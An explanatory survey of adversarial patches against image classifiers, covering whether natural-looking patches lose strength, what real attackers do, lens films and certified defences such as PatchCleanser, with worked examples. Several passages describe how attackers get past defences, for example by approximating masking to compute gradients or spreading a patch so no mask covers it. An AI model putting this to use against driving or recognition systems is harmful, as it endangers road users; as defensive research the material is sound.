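Some papers use a computer to rate how natural patches look. In *MAGIC* (2024), a language model gave the paper's own patches average naturalness scores of 0.89 to 0.99 in six settings, while the alternatives scored at most 0.77. Results from Li and colleagues give a reason to check such scores against human ratings. They tested 13 existing automatic measures on their car pictures, and the best had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A network they trained on the ratings reached 0.75 on simulated pictures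 but only 0.43 on real photographs. They did not test a language model, which might do better or worse.

### Does a natural look cost strength?

In principle, requiring a patch to look natural can never make the best possible attack stronger. Natural-looking patterns are a subset of all patterns, so the best of them can at most match the best pattern overall. The practical question is how much strength the attack loses.

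Within a single method, making a patch look more natural usually weakens the attack. As *MVPatch* (2023), which attacks detectors, gave naturalness more weight in the computation, its naturalness score rose from 36 to 81 and the attack became weaker. Twenty participants generally found patches scoring above 75 more natural, but further increases made little difference to them, so going beyond that point would weaken the attack for almost no benefit. In *CNCA* (2024), which computes camouflage for vehicles, people ranked the designs by naturalness, and the stronger attacks again looked less natural.

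Irshad and colleagues report a similar trade-off, but their measure is less suitable. As they increased the damage, the attack succeeded more often and the picture became less similar to the clean sign. A sign with real, heavy rust would also differ greatly from a clean one, so similarity to the clean sign is a poor measure of how natural the damage looks.

A method that looks more natural can also fool classifiers more often. On one of the two sign collections tested, computed wear looked the most natural and fooled eight classifiers 91% of the time on average, compared with 81% for shadows and 70% for laser beams. The flower patches made by Doan's group looked more natural than Brown's undisguised patch and matched it at fooling classifiers.

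Disguising an adversarial patch can have drawbacks that the average success rate doesn't show. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) reports that a natural-looking vehicle camouflage remained effective but weakened at certain viewing angles. In *LocalStyleFool* (2024), a study of attacks on video models, an attack with large visible patches needed the fewest queries but looked much less natural, so an attacker who wants a better disguise may have to query the model more often.

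### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer and colleagues ask how an attacker would make self-driving cars crash at a junction with a stop sign. The attacker does not need to be subtle and can change the sign or anything around it. The stickers made by Evtimov's group are far from subtle, but they still take a lot of effort and expertise and may not work on the model in a particular car.

The attacker could instead cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning. A fallen sign also "fools" the classifier in any light and from any angle, because there is no upright sign to recognise.

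Whether or not anyone attacks the car, its designers have to make it safe when wind blows a sign over, a junction lacks a sign it ought to have, a pedestrian wears a shirt with a road sign printed on it, or the classifier occasionally misreads an ordinary sign. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a classifier that resists faint changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs is not obviously an improvement.

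They apply the same reasoning to other cases. At a checkpoint with a human guard, an impostor would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to eyeglass frames that fool only the computer. A driver trying to avoid traffic fines could hide the number plate with fake mud or a retractable cover, so that a person reviewing the photographs couldn't read it either.

The argument is convincing about priorities in car design. It is weaker as a prediction about attackers, because it assumes that they don't mind being noticed. The claim that a fallen sign works every time is also untested, and a car with a map of stop signs might stop anyway. (The map would help against stickers too.)

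### When a patch could still be worth the effort

Human drivers notice a fallen sign, and somebody will put it back up. A patch that only computers misread could stay in place much longer. Suppose that 100 self-driving cars pass a sign each day, that a fallen sign affects all of them for one day, and that a sticker stays up for 60 days but works on only 5% of cars:

```
fallen sign:   100 cars ×  1 day   × 100%  =  100 failures
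sticker:       100 cars × 60 days  ×   5%  =  300 failures
```

With these numbers, the sticker breaks even at an average success rate of 1.7%. But a sticker may work every time on one car model and never on the others, as in the parking-lot tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, so an attacker without the right car to practise on might well cause no failures.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. But they argue that subtlety is an advantage, not a requirement, since an attacker who can't make an invisible change can still make a visible one. Their argument is an objection to research that allows only invisible changes, but it is compatible with studying patches that look ordinary.

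A computed attack can also be more predictable than a chance error. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. But Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, argues in a separate passage that for security it matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between many models. An attacker who wants an error at a chosen junction gains little from a classifier that misreads one stop sign in a thousand, but could use a pattern that works on most stop signs.

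People can also share such a pattern as a file. If one expert spends 200 hours computing a universal patch and 1,000 people each spend an hour printing and attaching it, the average is 1.2 hours per person, and only the expert needs to understand machine learning. Knocking over a sign is still quicker, so the file is most useful when easier options are unavailable or too conspicuous. Sharing a fixed pattern also helps the defender. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a significant advantage when the attacker has to move first, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them.

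Small perturbations have a different justification, as a minimal test of robustness. If nobody can see the change, the original label is clearly still correct, so researchers can score the test automatically, and a classifier that fails has a clear flaw. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended this in their 2014 paper as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. They add that the best solutions so far have mostly been fitted to the toy problem and have not carried over. Goodfellow still defends such work as basic research that can teach researchers something even when the attack has no practical use.

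### What attackers do in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined what is known about real attacks on machine learning systems. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, it found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the network's output was uncertain for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found that the attackers had used simple tricks known for decades.

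This sample could miss the most successful attacks, because it includes only pages about which the network was uncertain, not pages that made it confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues admit they can't prove that attackers never compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their conclusion for software that detects network intrusions, citing their work but offering no new evidence about attackers.

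The evidence also comes from websites and spam, not from objects in front of cameras. It applies to patches only through the general argument that an attacker will choose the easiest method that works. Real systems also often have several layers of protection. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four, so an attacker must get past the first three as well as fool the neural network in the last.

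The effort an attack takes is hard to measure. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries would make the winners' attack look easier, even though it may have taken far more working time.

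Researchers rarely consider how much money and time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, among 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Researchers therefore have mostly arguments, and few measurements, to show whether a patch is worth an attacker's effort.

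### A film on the camera lens

An attacker can also put the patch on the camera instead of the object. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used a translucent patch on the lens. The detector failed to find stop signs but still identified other objects correctly.

A translucent film mixes its own colour with the light from the scene. If *a* is its opacity, between 0 and 1, the patch equation becomes

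```
x_adv = (1 − a) * x + a * p
```

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and the film adds a dark tint with a value of 50. A bright spot of 200 becomes 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170, and a dark spot of 20 becomes 26. The film weakens the contrast but leaves the scene visible. A film this close to the lens is far out of focus, so it can add only soft blotches of colour.

The film moves with the camera and affects every picture. A sign's position in the picture changes as the car approaches, so the film has to work in each position. The attacker also needs to reach the camera. Covering the lens would then be simpler, but the fault would be obvious, while a camera that misses only stop signs may seem to be working normally.

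### Applying the four tests

The table applies the tests to eight examples. "Probably" marks a judgement that no experiment has tested directly.

| Example | Lasts across views? | True label still clear? | Looks ordinary? | Worth using? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster sticker beside a banana | Partly; it tolerates little rotation | Yes | Probably not | Only if the banana has to stay in view |
| Graffiti-like stickers on a sign | Often on research classifiers, rarely on commercial cars | Yes | Probably, as vandalism | Only if the attack has to go unnoticed |
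| Real sticker placed by search | Yes, on the faces tested | Yes | Depends on the setting | Yes, if a mask would attract attention |
| Written label | Unknown; the best-known result is one photograph | Yes | Probably | Yes, against a model that can read |
| One-pixel change | No | Yes | Easy to overlook | No; the attacker needs the image file |
| Screen | Partly; changing the pattern adds little | Yes | On a billboard, but not on a car door | Only if the attacker wants to switch it off |
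| Film on the lens | Probably, since it moves with the camera | Yes | Probably, unless someone inspects the camera | Only with access to the camera |
| Sign covered by another sign | Yes | No | Yes, if well made | Yes, if people may be misled too |

The covered sign fails only the test of the true label, because the classifier correctly names the sign that the camera records. Gilmer and colleagues warn that if an attacker can succeed without causing a labelling error, research on labelling errors may be missing something important about the system's security. The covered sign may be the most important case in the table for a car designer, but it is the least informative for someone who wants to know how a classifier differs from a person, since both would read the same wrong sign.

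The one-pixel change, by contrast, leaves no doubt about the true label, but its effect would not survive being photographed, and an attacker with access to the file could replace the whole image. It is useful for understanding the classifier.

The fourth test comes out differently for faces than for signs. People can't remove their face, and a guard would stop someone who covered their whole head, so a small sticker could be worth the trouble even if it works less reliably than a mask. Whether the sticker looks ordinary depends on the occasion, since a cartoon on the cheek is normal at a football match but strange at the door of a bank.

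Screens complicate the first test because an attacker may want a pattern that works from every angle but only for a moment. An effect that lasts all day gives people more time to find it. The billboard that stopped a Tesla showed its road sign for less than half a second.

The written label requires the least technical skill, yet it does well on most of the tests. It fits the pattern Apruzzese and colleagues describe, in which attackers guess instead of computing gradients. Its main weakness is the test of views, because the note must be large enough for the camera to resolve the letters, and a larger note covers more of the object and looks less ordinary.

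## How can a classifier be protected against patches?

Every defence relies on an assumption about patches, for example that a patch looks unlike the rest of the picture, that it resembles patches used in training, that it fits inside one small region, or that the mislabelled object will move in a way that doesn't suit its label. An attacker who violates the assumption can often get past the defence.

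### Removing unusual texture

Computed patches often contain sharp, irregular detail, and the classifier's output may be unusually sensitive to the pixels inside them. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes several defences that use these signs to find a patch, then cover it or paint over it.

Hayes (2018) computes a saliency map, which records how strongly each pixel affects the output, and masks dense clusters of influential pixels. Naseer and colleagues (2019) instead look for places where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and smooth them before classification. Both methods can damage ordinary pictures, because real objects also have sharp edges and important details.

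SentiNet (2020) cuts a suspicious region out of a picture and pastes it into others. A universal patch, like the toaster sticker, should change many of their labels, while an ordinary region, such as a piece of a dog's ear, should rarely do so. The pasted piece may also change a label by covering the main object, so a later defence, Jujutsu, pastes it where the picture contains little of importance. This kind of test suits universal patches but would presumably miss a patch that works on only one picture.

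Early defences of this type failed against attackers who took them into account, and *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) explains why. If the defence smooths the picture, the attacker can include the smoothing when computing the patch, as Athalye's group did with rotation and lighting, and find a pattern that still works afterwards. Masking is harder to include because a pixel is either masked or not, which gives no useful gradient. But the attacker can run the real defence to get the output and use a smooth approximation of the defence to compute the gradient.

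A patch also doesn't need unusual texture. The smoothness penalty that Sharif's group used for its eyeglass frames leaves less for a texture detector to find. The generated flowers made by Doan's group have roughly the texture of real flowers, so a rule strict enough to remove them would probably remove real ones too. Saliency isn't a reliable way to find a patch either, since the most sensitive region rarely overlapped the patch in the test by Karmon's group.

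Testing a defence against only one attack can make it look stronger than it is. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) attacked their own defence on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. It classified 77.2% correctly when the attack used 100 steps and one random position, but 69.9% when the attack used 200 steps and ten positions. A better attack might lower the figure further, but they also proved that no patch of the assumed size could push it below 63.6% on those pictures.

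### Training on patched images

Adversarial training can use patches instead of faint perturbations, but it takes a lot of computation. If computing one patch takes 100 gradient steps, training on a new patch for every picture takes roughly 100 times as long as ordinary training, and this covers only one position per picture. A square patch 32 pixels wide can be placed at 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so trying them all would take about 3.7 million gradient steps per picture.

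Researchers have found ways to train classifiers against patches with less computation. Gittings and colleagues train a generator to produce patches while the classifier learns to resist them. Rao and colleagues search for harmful patch positions during training. Sharma and colleagues report that this search improved robustness without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures, although it added computation. The result is encouraging because patches change pixels so much that training on them could easily reduce that accuracy.

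This kind of training doesn't guarantee protection against a new patch. For example, the face recognisers that Wei's group trained on pictures with one sticker gained little protection against a different sticker.

### Limiting what one region can contribute

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the prediction on a given picture. Its certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and for which the proof holds. No patch within those limits can reduce accuracy on the test set below this figure.

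One way to get such a proof is to cap the evidence from each part of the picture. In the earlier example with 49 cells, four patch cells outvoted the other 45 because nothing limited their scores. Suppose now that no cell may favour one class over another by more than 3 points:

```
45 cases of (+2)   =  +90
 4 cases of (−3)   =  −12
                     ----
total                 +78
```

The true class still wins, and the attacker would have to control at least 20 of the 49 cells to change the label. Capping each cell's evidence is therefore useful only if a patch can't reach many cells, which rules out a network like ResNet-50, where each cell can respond to the whole picture. Clipped BagNet (2020) combines a cap with a network whose cells each respond to a small area. *PatchGuard* (2020) also uses cells that respond to small areas, but it masks those with suspiciously strong evidence.

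Levine and Feizi (2020) classify many pieces of the picture separately and choose the class with the most votes. Suppose the pieces are vertical bands 25 pixels wide, with one starting at each of the 224 columns and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide touches 32 + 25 − 1 = 56 bands, so the attacker can change at most 56 votes. Each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to its rival, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than 112 votes. If "stop" has 170 votes and "yield" has 50, the worst result is 114 against 106, and "stop" still wins.

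Both approaches make the classifier judge small pieces of the picture, which greatly reduces its accuracy even on pictures without a patch. On ImageNet, *PatchGuard* labelled about 55% of these pictures correctly and the voting method 44%, while an undefended vision transformer reached 85%.

### Masking every possible position

Covering the patch with a plain grey square would be enough, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) therefore tries a square in every position. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of 5 by 5, it slides a 7 by 7 square across the picture one pixel at a time and classifies each of the 22 × 22 resulting pictures. Wherever the patch is, the square will cover it completely in a 3 by 3 block of positions, and the classifier should give the true label for all nine. In the simplest version,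 the system raises an alarm if two different labels each fill a block of this size.

The attacker then can't cause a wrong label without triggering the alarm, as long as the classifier can still read the digit under the square. But the attacker can deliberately trigger the alarm every time. At a checkpoint, a guard could take over, but a driverless car still needs a label for the object.

PatchCleanser gives an answer instead of an alarm. It works with any image classifier, including those with large receptive fields. The defender first chooses the largest patch to allow for and the number of mask positions along each axis. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k positions per axis, the spacing s and the mask width m are

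```
s  =  (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up   =  (224 − 32 + 1) / 6   →  33
m  =  p + s − 1                     =  32 + 33 − 1           =  64
```

The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, and at the same row numbers. The mask at column 0 covers columns 0 to 63, so it fully covers any patch that starts between columns 0 and 32. A patch that starts at column 33 falls under the next mask. These ranges of starting positions leave no gaps, so at least one of the 6 × 6 = 36 masks covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

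PatchCleanser then classifies the picture as follows:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks on its own and classify the results. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn and classify the results. If they all give the same label as the first mask did alone, return that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

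Suppose a stop sign has a patch that makes the classifier output "speed limit", and only one mask covers the patch completely:

```
one mask:                      33 "speed limit",  2 "yield",  1 "stop"

keep a "yield" mask, add 36:   not all "yield"    →  discard
keep the "stop" mask, add 36:  all "stop"         →  return "stop"
```

The "yield" masks fail because one of the added masks covers the patch, and the classifier then outputs "stop".

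### Why agreement guarantees the label

The proof starts with the clean picture. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label under every single mask and every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are

```
single masks                      36
pairs             36 × 35 / 2  =  630
                                  ---
total                             666
```

versions to check. Now an attacker adds any patch of the permitted size. Call the mask that covers it C. Once C is in place, none of the attacker's pixels remain, so the result is identical to the clean picture with C on it. None of the three steps can therefore return a wrong label:

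- In step 1, C gives the correct label, so the 36 labels can't all agree on a wrong one.
- In step 2, suppose a different mask gives a wrong label. When the defence adds C to it, the picture becomes a clean picture with two masks, which the classifier labels correctly. The labels disagree, and the wrong one fails the test.
- Step 3 could return a wrong label only if the most common label were wrong. But then C would be one of the masks tested in step 2. Every picture with C and a second mask is free of the patch and gets the correct label, so the defence would already have returned that label.

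The argument applies to any patch that fits under one mask, regardless of the patch's content or what the attacker knows. It covers a garish computed pattern, a natural-looking flower and a note with a word on it, so a defence of this kind doesn't have to determine whether a patch looks meaningful.

### Accuracy and running time

The table compares defences on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, using figures from Xiang and colleagues.

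| Defence | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 84.8% | none | 17 ms |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 12 ms |
| Levine and Feizi | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| *PatchGuard* | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 4 masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |

PatchCleanser with 36 masks lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Of every 1,000 test pictures, 621 are proven safe from any patch of this size, and the defence mislabels 161 even without an attack. It labels the other 218 correctly when they are clean, but the proof doesn't cover them, so an attack might work.

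Running time is the main practical drawback. The defended classifier takes about 40 times as long as the undefended one, mostly because it classifies at least 36 versions of each picture. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in 672 milliseconds. Xiang and colleagues suggest defending only some frames of a video or dividing the work between several processors. Their timings come from a single graphics card that is now old, so current hardware should be faster. But an attacked picture can take longer than an ordinary one, since every mask that leads to a different classification from the majority requires another round.

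The defence also depends on how well the classifier recognises partly hidden objects. Certified accuracy was generally higher for large objects, because a mask can hide a small one completely. Across classes, it ranged from 4% to 100%. Training on pictures with random squares cut out raised one convolutional network's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 41.6% to 53.0%, but the vision transformer's rose only from 59.4% to 62.1%.

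### Certifying traffic signs

Traffic sign classifiers are hard to protect because two signs may differ only in a small symbol at the centre. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With a normally trained ResNet-50, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the signs.

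In tests on a smaller network, a mask near the border caused an error on about 3% of signs, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. When a mask hides the digits, a speed limit of 30 looks like one of 50 or 80. Because a single error among the 666 checks prevents certification, none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test were certified.

The researchers then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, with extra masks near the centre. The defence stayed the same, so the proof still applied.

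| ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser | Clean signs | Certified | Signs with computed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| Training on masked signs | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The normally trained network labelled 76.6% of the patched signs correctly without any defence, and slightly fewer with PatchCleanser. Masked training made the defence useful but reduced accuracy on clean signs by 2.4 percentage points. Together, PatchCleanser and masked training lowered accuracy on clean signs from 99.2% to 93.7%, which is a large loss if attacks are rare.

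The evidence is preliminary because the researchers trained each network once, tested 2,000 signs and pasted the patches in digitally. They also don't report how many of the 651 speed-limit signs became certifiable. Training can't help a classifier read digits that are hidden from it, so signs with unique shapes or colours may account for much of the gain.

### Other recent certified defences

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim that their defence, *CertMask*, gets better results than PatchCleanser with one round of masking. They arrange the masks so that every possible patch lies under at least k of them. If the classifier's labels for the masked copies of an image disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common label. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image and k = 6, they report a certified accuracy of 75.5%,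 against 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

This figure needs caution because the theorems in the main paper prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that the voting rule then returns the correct label. For example, if six masks cover the patch and give "stop", and a seventh covers most of it and also gives "stop", there may be no label that appears exactly six times. The rule then returns the most common label, which the patch may determine.

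The claimed saving in time is also doubtful. The method's running time grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's worst-case time grows with the square of the number it uses. But by the paper's formula, the settings for a 2% patch require 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 masked versions of the image that PatchCleanser needs even in the worst case.

Researchers have also studied what someone using the classifier can learn from a certificate. PatchCleanser's check needs a clean picture and its true label, so researchers run it on test collections. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends such defences to classifiers that give a picture several labels, notes that the check serves only for evaluation. In a moving car, the true label of a sign is unknown, and so is whether someone has already put a patch on it.

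One could run the 666 checks on an incoming picture and certify it only if they all give the same label as the classifier. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this never certifies a picture on which a patch has fooled the classifier, if the clean version was certifiable. The mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which differs from the classifier's. The defence may still return the correct label, but it can't confirm that the label is safe.

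Their method adds further masks to distinguish a clean picture from one with a single patch, then applies a different check to each. It certified 35.1% of patched ImageNet pictures with a patch size of 16 pixels. The extra masks require much more computation. With a set of 36 masks, checking every combination of up to three would take 7,806 classifications, compared with 666 for combinations of up to two.

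### What the proof does not cover

The guarantee holds only if the defender estimates the patch's size well enough to choose a mask that can cover it. Larger masks allow for larger patches but hide more of the picture. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and to 20.5% for one of 112 by 112, a quarter of the picture. The most effective flower patches were far larger than the usual 2% limit.

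A moving camera makes it harder to estimate how much of the view a sticker will fill. If it fills 2% of the whole view from 20 metres away, it fills about 8% from 10 metres. Cropping the picture to the sign before classifying it would avoid this problem, but then the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the cropping.

Unusual shapes also require more masks. Xiang and colleagues show that six rectangles are enough to cover every rectangle with an area of up to 1% of the picture. When they allowed for all these shapes, certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures fell from 68.2% to 49.8%.

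Several separate patches are even harder to defend against. To remove two patches, the defence may need two masks instead of one, and the certificate then has to cover every combination of up to four masks. With 36 mask positions, there are 66,711 combinations. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%.

A patch spread over the picture violates the assumption of a single region. He and colleagues fooled PatchCleanser with such patches in digital and physical tests. In some cases, all the masked versions agreed on the wrong label, so a user who relied on this agreement would have accepted that label as certified. The proof is still correct, but it requires a mask that removes the whole patch, and no mask did so in these cases.

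PatchCleanser withstood the separate stickers designed by Eykholt's group, because masking some of them spoiled the pattern. To defeat PatchCleanser, an attack has to keep working when a mask hides any part of the pattern.

Masks also can't undo a change to the whole picture, such as a turned object, dim light, a faint perturbation of every pixel or a film over the lens, because the parts they leave uncovered are changed too. A shadow or projected pattern counts as a patch only if it is small enough for a mask to cover. A certificate applies to one picture, so a sign that is certifiable from the front may not be from the side.

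### Checking movement and other sensors

A system that tracks an object over several frames can ask whether the object's size and movement suit its label. Suppose a sign is 25 pixels wide in one frame and 37.5 pixels wide after the car has driven 10 metres straight towards it. Its distance in the first frame was

```
10 m × 37.5 / (37.5 − 25)  =  30 m
```

If an object one metre wide spans 1,000 pixels when it is one metre from the camera, the sign's true width is 25 × 30 / 1,000 = 0.75 metres. If the classifier labels the sign "bus", the system can reject the label because no bus is that narrow. The attacker would have to make the object look like a bus and also grow in the image like one.

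This check works best when the true and false classes differ in size or motion. It can't catch a stop sign labeled "speed limit", since both signs are about the same size and neither moves. It also needs a detector or tracker to measure the object, so it fails if an attack hides the object from them.

Requiring a label to persist across frames would stop some brief attacks, like the road sign on the billboard, but not a sticker that works throughout the approach. The system also can't treat every change of label as an attack, because Shankar's group found that classifiers sometimes change their labels on near-identical frames even without one. Certified defences for video could offer more protection, but Lyu and colleagues mention them only as future work.

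A depth sensor could expose tricks other than patches. If someone projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) would find a flat surface where the person should be. But a real stop sign with stickers has the same shape as one without them, so measuring its depth doesn't help identify the correct label. A second camera would record the same stickers, and a similar model might make the same mistake.

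A map could help with signs, because the car would know where to expect them. But it can't confirm a temporary sign at roadworks, and an old map may list a sign that is no longer there.

When two sensors disagree, the system still has to decide which one to trust. If it brakes whenever they disagree, to be safe, an attacker can stop the car by causing a disagreement, much as one can trigger the alarm in the defence by McCoyd and colleagues. If it always trusts the camera, the other sensor adds no protection.
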